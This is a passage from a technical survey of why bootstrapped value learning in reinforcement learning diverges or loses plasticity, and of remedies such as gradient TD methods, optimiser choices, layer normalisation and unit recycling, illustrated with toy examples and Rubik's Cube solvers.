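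If an optimiser multiplies each weight's step by its own fixed positive factor, gradient descent with small steps still reaches the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Bootstrapped updates have no such guarantee. In Fairbank and Alonso's example, training two slopes directly converges, but training two mixtures of them diverges. An optimiser that mixes the updates of different weights has the same effect as changing the mixtures, so it can make a convergent method diverge or a divergent one converge.

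Some failures occur with any optimiser. The two-state formula has only one weight, so there are no gradient components to mix, and rescaling the steps changes how fast w moves away from 0 but not the direction. An optimiser also cannot supply a missing boundary condition. ADI's shifted values, c + 2 − d, match their targets for every c, so the gradient is zero there and training stops.

### Following the full gradient

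Baird's 1995 paper, the source of the star example, also proposed a remedy, the residual-gradient method. It restores the missing term, which comes from the effect of the weights on the target:

w ← w + α δ [ ∇v(s) − γ∇v(s′) ], where δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

For a fixed policy and fixed sampling proportions, this is gradient descent on the average squared gap δ², so small steps can't make that average grow. In the two-state example with equal sampling, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, this update shrinks w by 4.8% per step, whereas the standard update makes w grow.

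The residual-gradient method can give a different answer from the standard update, though. Suppose a single number b estimates the cost-to-go of squares 1, 2 and 3 on the four-square line, with the goal fixed at 0. The gap between the target and the estimate is 1 − b at square 1. At the other two squares it is always 1, because b appears in both the target and the estimate and cancels. The residual-gradient method minimises the sum of the squared gaps, so it settles at b = 1. The standard update stops when the gaps average zero, at b = 3. The true costs are 1, 2 and 3, so neither method finds the best single estimate, which is 2.

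Random outcomes cause another error in the residual-gradient method, even when a table stores a separate value for each state. Suppose state A leads with equal chance to B, which then ends the task with a reward of 1, or to C, which ends it with 0. Without a discount, the true values of A, B and C are 1/2, 1 and 0, but the method settles at 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4. Even when all the values are right, A's value differs from the value of whichever state comes next, and the method shrinks this gap by pulling the values of B and C toward A's.

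To avoid this, the method would have to reduce the square of the average gap at each state instead of the average of the squares. That requires two independent sampled moves from the same state, one for the gap and one for the gradient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requirement, called the double-sampling problem, makes the method hard to use without a simulator that can repeat a move. The problem doesn't arise for the Rubik's Cube, because its moves have no random outcomes.

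The residual-gradient method is slow on the cube too. When a state's estimated cost is too low, the update raises it but also lowers the estimate for the next state, which may already be right. On a line of 26 squares, with the estimates stored in a table, value iteration is exact after 26 sweeps. The residual-gradient method needs roughly 400 sweeps to halve the slowest-shrinking error, even with α = 0.5, which is about the largest stable step size.

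### Gradient temporal-difference methods

Sutton and colleagues introduced gradient temporal-difference methods in 2009 to keep the standard method's solution without its divergence. These methods train a second function h(s), with its own weights θ, to estimate the average gap at state s. Because h averages over many visits, it takes the place of the second independent sample. One version, GTD2, uses h in place of the sampled gap:

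w ← w + α h(s) [ ∇v(s) − γ∇v(s′) ]

Another, TDC, keeps the standard update and subtracts a correction:

w ← w + α [ δ∇v(s) − γh(s)∇v(s′) ]

Both train h in the same way:

θ ← θ + α [ δ − h(s) ] ∇h(s)

The objective depends on which functions h can represent. If h could be any function, GTD2 would minimise the squared average gap, like the residual-gradient method with double sampling. If h is a weighted sum of the same features that a linear value formula uses, GTD2 minimises only the part of the gaps that the formula could correct. That part is zero at the standard method's fixed point. For linear formulas and a fixed policy, GTD2 and TDC converge to that fixed point even off-policy. They therefore have the same errors as the standard method at that point, and would settle at 3 on the four-square line with one shared number.

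A third version, TDRC, adds a penalty −βθ to the update of θ. The penalty pulls h toward zero and so moves the method back toward the standard update. Earlier tests that Elelimy and colleagues cite found TDRC with β = 1 better than TDC on several problems. But the penalty can cost the guarantee. The table gives the average change of w in the two-state example, with the settings above and with h fitted to the gaps for each w:

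| Update | Change in w per step |
|---|---|
| Standard semi-gradient | +4.7% |
| Residual gradient | −4.8% |
| GTD2 or TDC | −0.9% |
| TDRC with β = 1 | +0.7% |

TDRC converges here only if β is below 0.47.

The guarantees are weaker for neural networks. Zeng and colleagues prove convergence for a version of TDC in which the last layer learns faster than the earlier ones. They assume a fixed policy, bounded weights, a smooth network and features that never become redundant. Even then, training only approaches a point where the loss is locally flat, which may not be a good solution.

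Elelimy and colleagues extended all three methods to deep networks with λ-returns, which are weighted averages of multi-step targets of every length, and built two algorithms from them. One of these, Gradient PPO, changes PPO, a common method that trains a policy alongside a value network. It adds a network for h and recomputes the targets after every update, because the correction needs the current gradient of the target. On four simulated control tasks, with 30 runs each, Gradient PPO clearly beat PPO on two, did about as well on the other two, and ran at the same speed. But Gradient PPO was tuned for these tasks, while PPO ran with its usual settings. PPO also trains on data from its own recent policy, so the comparison is weak evidence about off-policy divergence.

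QRC(λ) is a stricter test because it is a form of Q-learning that uses each move once and then discards it, with no target network and plain gradient steps. It scored higher than ordinary Q(λ) on all five MinAtar games, and also higher than StreamQ, which relies on a specially designed optimiser and starting weights. In both programs, TDRC did best despite having the weakest guarantee. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) later improved QRC(λ) by adding a separate loss that trains the network's features.

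### When a step moves every value toward its target

Corrected gradients replace the standard update. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, asked instead when the standard update is safe. To a first approximation, one average step changes the list of all action values from Q to

Q + αKD (TQ − Q)

TQ is the list of targets and D contains the sampling shares ρ. Each entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the gradients at state-action pairs i and j, and measures how much a correction at j also changes the value at i. When the values are stored in a table, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

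If K stays fixed, the step is a contraction toward the correct values when two conditions hold for every i:

αKᵢᵢρᵢ < 1

(1 + γ) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Kᵢⱼ| ρⱼ ≤ (1 − γ) Kᵢᵢρᵢ

The upper condition limits the step size so that a value doesn't overshoot its target. The lower one limits generalisation between states. It doesn't contain α, so a smaller learning rate can't make up for too much spillover. At γ = 0.99, a value's own training must move it at least 199 times as strongly as the combined spillover from other values. At γ = 0.9, the factor is 19. Without a discount, as on the cube, the condition allows no spillover, so only a table-like network could meet it.

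Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive. It is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The two-state formula violates it however the samples are split between the states, yet training converges if enough of them come from state 2.

They also measured K in newly initialised networks on data from three simulated control tasks. Spillover grew with depth and was largest in networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. It was smaller in networks with sine activations.

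Their algorithm, PreQN, cancels the spillover within each batch:

1. Draw a batch of moves and compute each one's gap and gradient.
2. Build K for the batch and solve KZ = gaps for the numbers Z.
3. Update the weights with Z in place of the gaps, so that each value should move by α times its own gap.
4. Shrink the step until the actual changes in the batch's values point in nearly the same direction as the gaps.

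On five simulated control tasks, PreQN performed about as well as two standard methods, TD3 and soft actor-critic, doing better on some tasks and worse on others. It did so with one value network, no target network and plain gradient steps without momentum or rescaling. It was more than 50% slower than soft actor-critic. With ReLU networks it occasionally diverged, and a lower learning rate stopped this but noticeably reduced performance. Cancelling spillover within a batch does not prevent spillover to states outside it.

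Such a method makes training converge on Baird's star if the batch contains all six states. K is then invertible, and the values follow damped value iteration, as they would in a table. In the two-state example, K isn't invertible because one weight can't move two values independently. The step only moves w toward its best fit to both targets, so training diverges under the same condition as with a target network.

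### RMSProp and Adam when targets move

RMSProp keeps a running average u of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by its square root. Adam, the most common optimiser in deep reinforcement learning, also replaces the gradient g with a running average m, called momentum. With the usual settings, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

u ← 0.999u + 0.001g²

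w ← w − α m̂ / √û

Here, after t updates, m̂ = m/(1 − 0.9ᵗ) and û = u/(1 − 0.999ᵗ). The divisions correct for starting both averages at zero.

The division keeps most steps near the size α, however large the error. With the average gradient of the two-state example and α = 0.1, w therefore still grows without limit, but roughly in a straight line. It takes about 600 updates to reach 100 times its starting value, compared with 100 updates for plain gradient steps.

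Rescaling works badly when the gradients suddenly change size. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, and a new target copy raises it to 10. Momentum adjusts within a few dozen updates, but the squared average takes about a thousand, so Adam's steps rise to about five times their usual size. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) identifies such jumps as a cause of poor performance. Its variant, Adam-Rel, restarts the count t whenever the targets change. If m and u keep their values, the correction shrinks the steps after each restart, and in this example they never exceed their usual size.

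Momentum can also be out of date, because after a target copy m still contains gradients that point toward the old targets. This is brief when there are thousands of updates between copies, but in ADI, where the targets change every round, m would always mix gradients from several sets of targets. Basic RMSProp avoids this because it has no m. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2021) proposed a correction that adjusts the stored gradients as the weights change. Asadi and colleagues (2023) reset the optimiser's averages from time to time, which improved the stability of value-based methods.

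Momentum doesn't remove the feedback behind divergence. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, analyse Adam late in training, when they can treat the network's gradients, the preferred actions and Adam's rescaling as constant. The gaps e then follow

eₜ₊₁ = [ (1 + β₁)I + α(1 − β₁)S ] eₜ − β₁eₜ₋₁

where β₁ is the momentum rate, 0.9 above. S is the spillover into the targets, multiplied by γ, minus the effect on the estimates themselves. If every eigenvalue of S has a negative real part, small enough steps make the gaps shrink to zero. In the two-state example the corresponding number is positive, and momentum of 0.9 only slows the growth of w from 4.7% to 3.6% per update.

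Qiao and colleagues therefore try to change S. Their optimiser, AdamO, adds a small push after each Adam step to keep each layer's weight matrix close to orthogonal, so that it roughly preserves lengths and angles. They keep the push out of Adam's running averages and limit how far it may work against the main loss. They tested AdamO on D4RL, a standard set of recorded-data tasks, by using it to train the value networks in six existing methods. On simulated walking and running tasks, TD3+BC, a simple method that often collapsed on this data, gained the most, with its average score rising from 29.6 to 66.1. The other five methods gained 10% to 13%. On a set of robot-hand tasks, one of the stronger methods lost 2%.

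For the Rubik's Cube, ADI used RMSProp and DeepCubeA used Adam. Neither group published a comparison of optimisers, and the two methods differed in several other ways, so these results don't show that the choice of optimiser prevented any failure. Adam wasn't enough to keep DeepCubeA stable when its target copy changed at every iteration.

### A stable answer to a different question

Even when training converges, an adaptive optimiser can change the value it converges to. Suppose a state ends the task at once, with a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its value is 1. When the estimate is 1, the gap is 9 after a reward and −1 otherwise. RMSProp updates u, its running average of squared gradients, before dividing the new gradient by √u, so the rare large gap shrinks its own step, while the small gaps barely affect theirs. However much data it trains on, the estimate settles at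 about 0.8 if u keeps 95% of its old value at each update, and at about 0.996 if u keeps 99.9%.

An and Huo (2026), in *Adaptive Optimizers Can Get a Policy Ranking Wrong*, analyse this shift for linear temporal-difference learning with a fixed policy. They show that the shift is roughly proportional to the weight given to each new squared gradient, and that momentum doesn't generally remove it. When samples come from one continuous run, successive gaps are related, which adds to the shift.

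The shift differs between policies, so it can reverse their ranking. In a model of New York taxis with a rate of 0.95, the optimiser ranked four pairs of rules for idle cabs in the wrong order. In a model of battery trading, the usual Adam settings also reversed some close pairs. The best rule still ranked first in both models, but its estimated value was wrong by about 4% in one battery test and by a fifth in a larger taxi model with standard Adam.

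To correct the shift, An and Huo train again on the same data with the rate adjusted to halve the shift, then subtract the old result from twice the new one. This corrected nearly all the wrong orderings. In the larger taxi model, it corrected all of them but removed only about half of the shift in value. Their proofs don't cover neural networks. On a puzzle without random outcomes, a network that matched every target exactly would have no gaps left to rescale, so any shift would come from imperfect fitting.

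### Curvature and larger networks

RMSProp and Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately. Curvature-based optimisers multiply the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that also describes how the weights relate to each other. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full matrix would have 262,144 rows. Kronecker-factored optimisers approximate it with two matrices of 512 rows each. PreQN does a similar calculation, but only for the samples in one batch.

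*Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) used such an optimiser, Kron, to train deeper networks. The researchers started from PQN, a form of Q-learning that relies on layer normalisation and has no target network or stored data. As they added layers, the scores collapsed and the gradients shrank almost to zero. Image classifiers collapsed similarly when the researchers repeatedly shuffled the training labels, but not when the labels stayed fixed. So moving targets can cause this failure without any bootstrapping.

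Replacing PQN's usual optimiser, a variant of Adam, with Kron prevented the collapse. So did adding skip connections that pass the image features directly to every later layer. With both changes, PQN scored higher than the original in 90% of 57 Atari games, and the median gain was 83%. The same changes to PPO, together with layer normalisation, gave a median gain of 31%. They also generally improved the offline methods that Park and colleagues tested on long robot tasks.

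Of the advanced optimisers, only Kron consistently trained the larger networks. Shampoo, which also uses relations between weights, and Apollo, which estimates curvature for each weight separately, performed poorly in PPO and PQN even after extensive tuning. AdaBelief, a relative of Adam, was somewhat more robust. Kron lengthened training from 51 minutes to 1 hour 59 minutes for the smallest network, and from 1 hour 27 minutes to 7 hours 42 minutes for the largest. Most of the Atari results come from only three runs per setting.

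A simpler way to treat layers differently is to give them different learning rates. In Zeng and colleagues' tests of deep Q-learning on four Atari games, giving the last layer a learning rate 3 to 10 times that of the others worked as well as or better than using a single rate. Using the higher rate for every layer made training unstable or lowered the final scores.

Few studies have tested other curvature-based optimisers in value learning so far. *Error whitening* (2026) compared AdamW, a common version of Adam, with SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, in fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a network to bootstrapped targets. In one simple environment, SOAP learned a successful policy from 50,000 recorded moves, less than a tenth of what AdamW needed. Shampoo, by contrast, failed on Atari, but the tasks and training methods were very different.

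Muon, an optimiser popular for training language models, adjusts each weight matrix's update so that no single direction dominates it. *SMAC* (2026) used it in place of Adam to stabilise training on recorded data before a program began practising for itself. Performance didn't drop at the switch in any environment, whereas most competing methods lost much of theirs. But *SMAC* attributes the smooth transfer mainly to a penalty it adds to the value network's training. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes Muon without momentum, so that no old gradients carry over between batches, but it uses this to train a language model's policy, not bootstrapped values, and includes no controlled comparison with other optimisers.

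## Collapse inside the network, and normalisation as a remedy

When Creus Castanyer and colleagues made Q-learning networks deeper, the networks collapsed. The layers that compute the networks' values had largely stopped responding to training, but the values didn't grow without limit.

Each unit in a network layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through an activation function such as ReLU. The network's value is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last layer before it, which are called the network's features. Unlike a linear formula, whose features are fixed, a network learns its features, so training can also damage them.

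### Rank, dormant units and plasticity

A network loses rank when the features of different states become nearly the same, or become mixtures of a few shared patterns. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) measures this by putting the features of a batch of states into a matrix, one row per state, and computing its singular values, which give the strength of each independent pattern in the rows. The effective rank is the number of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 99% of their sum. If the singular values are 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5, the effective rank is 3.

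Dormant units output almost nothing for any input. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) scores each unit by dividing its average absolute output by the average for its layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. In a layer of four units with average absolute outputs of 4, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.1 only the last unit is dormant. A ReLU unit that outputs exactly 0 for every input passes back no gradient, so training can't change its incoming weights.

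Plasticity is a network's ability to keep fitting new targets. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues measure it by copying the network at some point in training, training the copy for 2,000 steps on new random targets, and recording the error that remains. If a copy from late in training ends with a larger error than a copy from the start, the network has lost plasticity. Other researchers also use the word for the ability to do well on new data, as *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out.

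None of these measures shows whether the values are right. On the four-square line, the formula wd has a single feature, the distance d, so its rank is 1, but it is exact when w = 1. A network with full rank and no dormant units can still output ADI's shifted values, c + 2 − d, which are wrong by c everywhere. Divergence is a separate failure that concerns the size of the values or weights. These failures can lead to one another, though. If many states have nearly the same features, correcting one state's value also changes the others, including those that supply its target.

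### Why bootstrapping can shrink the features

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues tracked the effective rank of networks trained on Atari games, simulated control tasks and small grid worlds. When training used recorded data, the rank dropped in all three settings after an initial learning period. On Atari, only 20 to 100 of the possible 512 components remained active, and performance generally fell along with the rank. Using four times as much data didn't prevent the drop. When the program collected its own data, more updates per move made the rank fall earlier and further.

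They then changed one part of the training at a time, mostly on grid worlds, where they could compute the true values. The rank still fell when they restarted the network from new random weights before every round of fitting, and also when they kept the policy fixed. It stayed high when the network learned the true values directly, and didn't collapse when the labels were complete reward totals. These results suggest that bootstrapping causes the collapse.

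Their explanation starts from a known tendency of gradient descent in deep networks, which is that strong patterns in the features grow faster than weak ones. A limited number of training steps therefore reproduces the weak patterns incompletely. This preference for simple fits is often useful in ordinary supervised learning. But with bootstrapping, each round's targets come from the previous incomplete fit, so the weak patterns fade further with every round.

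A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every state leads back to itself with a fixed reward, γ is 0.99, and each fit reproduces a fraction a of some pattern in its targets. If the rewards contain that pattern with strength 1, the true values contain it with strength 100. A single fit to the true values gives 100a, while repeated bootstrapped fits settle at a/(1 − γa):

| Fraction reproduced per fit | One fit to the true values | Repeated bootstrapped fits |
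|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.99 |

Bootstrapping repeatedly fits the network to its own predictions, so a pattern that each fit weakens by a tenth almost disappears, while a pattern that every fit reproduces exactly keeps its full strength. The remaining features therefore capture fewer differences between states.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues prove a general form of this result for a fixed policy, using a simplified mathematical model in place of the network. A separate analysis of networks without activation functions predicts the drop when the values are already close to their fixed point, because the rewards then add little new detail to each round's targets. Neither proof applies to ordinary deep networks.

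They also tried to prevent the drop with a penalty equal to the square of the largest singular value minus the square of the smallest. The penalty was the only change to each program, so the test isolates its effect. On small sets of recorded Atari data, it improved DQN in all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, a method designed for recorded data, in 11 of the 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. When the programs collected their own data, the penalty helped Rainbow, an improved DQN, by a median of 20.6% but made plain DQN 11.5% worse. They conclude that the penalty treats a symptom and not the root cause.

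### Dormant units and moving targets

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units rose steadily while DQN learned to play Atari games. To find out why, they first trained a network to classify images. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell during training. When they shuffled the labels from time to time, the number jumped at each shuffle.

In reinforcement learning the training data change as well as the targets, because a better policy reaches different states. To separate the two effects, Sokar and colleagues trained DQN on a fixed set of recorded moves, and the number of dormant units still rose. The number fell when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with fixed random numbers. This suggests that units go dormant mainly because of moving targets rather than changing data.

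Most units that became dormant stayed dormant, and removing them during training didn't change the scores, so the network was using only some of its units. The network had also become harder to train. Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant units to copy the outputs of a successful DQN. This network got worse as training went on, while a new network with the same design kept improving.

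The remedy, ReDo, checks for dormant units at regular intervals, gives each one new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. If the unit was completely silent, the network's output stays the same, but the unit can now learn again. In tests on 17 Atari games, DQN usually got worse with more updates per move, while with ReDo it improved. Recycling random units or the most active ones instead made performance collapse.

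Other simple changes helped less than ReDo. Networks two and four times as wide had about the same percentage of dormant units, and a different activation function reduced the number only slightly. Dividing the learning rate by four helped more, but not as much as ReDo at the ordinary rate.

These results and the rank experiments measure different things. Shuffled labels can produce dormant units without any bootstrapping. Bootstrapping can reduce the rank even in a network that is reinitialised every round and so can't accumulate damage to its weights.

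### Low rank does not always mean poor performance

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested how well rank predicts scores. Within a narrow range of settings, higher rank went with better scores on Atari, as in the earlier work. With more network designs and training settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed rank matched the best scores from the narrow range, and some with high rank scored poorly.

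The activation function explains part of the difference. Gulcehre and colleagues trained DQN with 256 combinations of settings on the games Asterix and Gravitar. Rank and score were strongly related in networks with ReLU, but not in those with tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1. In their reference setup, switching from ReLU to tanh raised the effective rank by about 67, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered it by about 54. Such changes can alter the rank without a matching change in the score.

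A low rank can mean that a network has barely started learning or that it has broken down. In networks with ReLU, the rank first collapsed within a few updates while the program learned simple behaviour, but this did no lasting harm. It then rose as play improved. In some long runs it collapsed again, often to 1, together with the score, and many units had stopped activating. Gulcehre and colleagues saw this late collapse only with bootstrapped training on recorded data, but found that bootstrapping alone couldn't explain it and that suitable settings could prevent it.

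No other single measurement has explained the loss of plasticity better. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that none of shrinking updates, dormant units and falling rank accounts for it in every setting it tested. Lyle and colleagues reached the same conclusion about rank, silent units and the size of the weights, and found that networks often lost plasticity without having silent units.

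### Several causes of lost plasticity

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so removing one can leave the others in place.

One cause of collapse is a shift in the weighted sums that units compute before the activation function. When the targets change suddenly, the gradients are large and tend to push a unit's sum up or down for all inputs at once. Adam strengthens this push because its steps grow when gradients jump. If a ReLU unit's sum becomes negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. If the sum becomes positive for every input, the unit still passes on gradients but is linear. A network with many of these linear units can represent fewer functions, although they don't count as dormant.

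Weight growth is another cause. Large weights make the error change more sharply with each step, and if the weights grow faster in some layers than in others, the same step size becomes too large for some layers and too small for others. Chen and colleagues track a related sign, the spike ratio, which measures how far extreme weights stand out within a layer.

A third cause is specific to predicting numbers. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict random numbers for images, all shifted upwards by the same constant, and then gave them new targets. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks fitted the new targets, because their features had come to encode mainly the constant rather than the differences between images. The targets of value networks often contain a large shared constant like this. If a program can earn 1 per move and γ is 0.99, its values approach 100, while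 the choice of the next action may change them by only about 1. Similarly, the costs-to-go of thoroughly scrambled cubes cluster around 21 moves, and those of neighbouring cubes differ by just one.

The damage also depends on how suddenly targets change. When Lyle and colleagues repeatedly replaced 1% of the labels in an image task, the network kept learning almost normally. When they replaced 10% at a time, performance declined much faster, even though the total number of replaced labels was the same. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* also finds a smaller loss when tasks change gradually. These results suggest that, for value networks, a target copy that moves slowly may do less harm than one that jumps every few thousand updates.

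In the image tasks, the best combination was layer normalisation, which controls the sums, plus a penalty on large weights. With this combination, accuracy tended to rise over 20 successive tasks instead of falling. It didn't fully carry over to reinforcement learning, where the weight penalty interfered with learning on Atari. Layer normalisation alone gave modest gains on the 57 Atari games and improved results on nearly all the simulated control tasks, most of all those with a humanoid body.

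### How layer normalisation limits unfamiliar inputs

Layer normalisation rescales the outputs h₁, …, h_k of a layer separately for each input:

LN(h)ᵢ = (hᵢ − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h)

The result always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, however large the original numbers were. Most networks then scale and shift each output by learned amounts.

Suppose a layer has three units that compute 3x, x and −x from a single input x, and the value is the sum of their outputs after ReLU. For positive x the value is 4x, so a network trained only on data near x = 1, where the value is 4, gives 400 at x = 100. With normalisation before the ReLU, the three numbers become 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for every positive x, so the value is 1.22 at both points and the network cannot distinguish them. If each unit also adds a constant before normalisation, the value can vary with x near the training data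 and level off further away.

The general bound is short. The value is a weighted sum of the features, so it can't exceed the length of the weight vector w times the length of the feature vector. ReLU never makes a vector longer. If normalisation gives the vector length 1 before the ReLU, then

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

for every state and action, including ones that never came up in training. Standard layer normalisation gives k units a combined length of √k, so the bound becomes √k‖w‖. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, use this argument to explain why layer normalisation prevents extreme overestimates. Bootstrapped targets often use the values of actions that are missing from the data, and without a bound those values can be arbitrarily high.

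Ball and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on batches split evenly between new and recorded experience. The values diverged on complex tasks, and layer normalisation in the value networks stopped this. In a smaller test, they trained networks on points on a circle, labelled with their distance from the centre. Outside the circle, the ordinary network's outputs grew without limit, while the normalised network's outputs stayed bounded.

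The bound limits values only for a given w, and training can still increase w. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) examine this feedback in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*. They compute the matrix S from the analysis of AdamO, and predict divergence if its largest eigenvalue is positive.

Yue and colleagues' predictions were accurate. In theory, when a two-layer network is trained with plain gradient steps, the inverse of its values falls linearly to zero, so the values become infinite at a specific update. From the values at updates 450 to 500, they predicted a breakdown at update 605, and the run broke down there. With Adam, the weights grow linearly, as in the two-state example. The value is roughly a product of the layers' weights, so in a three-layer network it grows with the cube of the number of updates.

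Layer normalisation lowered the eigenvalue. In the diverging runs, the actions with the highest predicted values lay at the edge of the allowed range, far from the recorded ones. In a normalised network, correcting the value of a recorded action has less effect on the values of such distant actions. With layer normalisation, training worked even with 1% of the recorded data, where earlier methods had failed. On two simulated tasks, soft actor-critic with layer normalisation also worked without a slowly updated target network.

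The effect of normalisation depends on which network it is added to. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested it in TD3+BC, a method with separate policy and value networks. Normalising the value network made training faster and more stable, but on one of the two tasks, normalising only the policy network gave worse results than using no normalisation. The test was small, with three runs per setting, but the result fits the explanation that normalisation works by limiting the values.

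### Training without a target network

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) prove in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that layer normalisation combined with a weight penalty can make bootstrapped training converge without a target network, even on off-policy data. They divide the possible causes of instability into the mismatch between the data and the policy, and the curvature of the network.

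The two-state example shows how normalisation helps with the mismatch. Training can diverge there because the feature of state 2 is twice that of state 1. If both features had length 1, both values would be w. The gap at either state would then be −(1 − γ)w, and every small step would shrink w, whatever the sampling proportions.

In a real network, features with equal lengths can still point in different directions. Suppose the output weights are off by some vector e. This error changes the value of a sampled state by some amount p and the value of the next state by q. Up to the step size, the average update makes the error grow if

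γpq − p²

is positive on average. For a given q, this expression is largest when p = γq/2, where it equals γ²q²/4. Without normalisation, q can be arbitrarily large. If the features have length at most 1, q can't exceed the length of e, so the expression is at most γ²/4 times the squared length of e. This limit doesn't depend on which states the data contain. At γ = 0.99, γ²/4 is 0.245, and a penalty that shrinks the output weights slightly faster than this cancels any growth.

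Curvature matters because the gap between target and estimate multiplies the network's second derivatives. In the spiral example, a strongly curved formula made even on-policy training diverge. A very wide network is almost linear in its weights near any given point. Gallici and colleagues show that this remains true with layer normalisation, so the curvature term shrinks as the width grows.

The theorem assumes:

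- a discount below 1 and bounded rewards;
- step sizes that shrink over time, and weights that stay within a fixed range;
- samples that cover all states and actions, or that come from a process that settles into fixed long-run proportions;
- smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU;
- a network wider than some finite size, which the theorem doesn't specify;
- the weight penalty.

The penalty also changes the solution. For example, a single state with a feature of 1 that leads back to itself and earns 1 per move has a value of 100 when γ = 0.99. A penalty of 0.245 moves the fixed point to 1/(0.01 + 0.245), or about 3.9. Gallici and colleagues warn that strong penalties pull the values toward 0 and recommend using as small a penalty as possible. On Baird's star, a small penalty together with layer normalisation was enough to prevent divergence, and most of the benefit came from the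 normalisation. In their other experiments, layer normalisation worked without a penalty. The guarantee therefore applies to a more heavily penalised problem than the ones they solved. It also doesn't apply to puzzles without a discount.

They used this result to build PQN, the algorithm whose network Creus Castanyer and colleagues later made deeper. PQN plays many copies of a game in parallel, trains on the new moves and then discards them. It reached Rainbow's median score on Atari in roughly one fiftieth of the time, though it needed more frames. It matched or exceeded human scores in 40 of the 57 games.

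Because PQN differs from DQN in several ways, Gallici and colleagues tested its parts separately. On ten Atari games, removing layer normalisation clearly lowered the scores, and replacing the λ-returns with one-step targets also made them much worse. Adding a large store of old data gave the same final performance but took about six times as long. Layer normalisation is therefore only part of the reason that PQN works without a target network. This fits the results of Vincent and colleagues, whose networks had layer normalisation but still did worse without a target network.

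Layer normalisation doesn't preserve features in every network either. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that deeper versions of PQN had more dormant units and lower effective rank, despite the normalisation. The deeper networks' error surfaces were almost flat, whereas Lyle and colleagues found that error surfaces grew sharper as networks lost plasticity.

### Batch, weight and hyperspherical normalisation

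Batch normalisation uses the same formula as layer normalisation, but computes each unit's mean and standard deviation across all inputs in a batch. A state's estimated value therefore depends on the other states in its batch. If a unit outputs 10 for some state, the result is 1 in a batch with mean 8 and standard deviation 2, but −1 in a batch with mean 12 and the same standard deviation. This is a particular problem for bootstrapping, because a unit's average output can differ between the states being estimated and the next states that supply their targets.

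CrossQ, a variant of soft actor-critic without target networks, handles this by computing the averages over a mixture of both kinds of states. It also needs other adjustments, which made PQN worse when Gallici and colleagues added them. On their ten Atari games, batch normalisation throughout the network could lower the scores. It helped a lot on Craftax, a survival game with thousands of input numbers that are mostly zero, but normalising only the inputs gave most of the benefit. Lyle and colleagues found that batch normalisation interfered with learning on Atari.

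DeepCubeA used batch normalisation in its hidden layers but still needed a delayed copy of the network. Agostinelli and colleagues didn't test whether the normalisation helped.

With either kind of normalisation, the size of the weights before it no longer affects the output. If all incoming weights of a layer become ten times as large, the normalised result stays the same, but the gradient becomes a tenth as large. A plain gradient step then changes the direction of the weights only a hundredth as much. Adam keeps its steps about the same size, so the direction changes a tenth as much. A normalised network whose weights keep growing therefore learns more and more slowly, even though its values look healthy.

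Weight normalisation prevents this by rescaling each unit's incoming weights to a fixed length. In *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, Palenicek and colleagues (2025) added it to CrossQ, which had trouble when training made many updates per move. Performance then scaled reliably on 25 simulated control tasks without network resets. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of weight normalisation, but only when batch normalisation is also used. In Lyle and colleagues' image tasks, fixing the total size of each layer's weights slowed learning.

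Hyperspherical normalisation rescales the weights and features to length 1, so that both lie on a sphere. SimbaV2, a 2025 design for soft actor-critic, uses it to train larger networks and did very well on 57 control tasks. SimbaV2 also predicts a distribution of values and rescales the rewards, so its results reflect all three techniques.

### Resetting parts of the network

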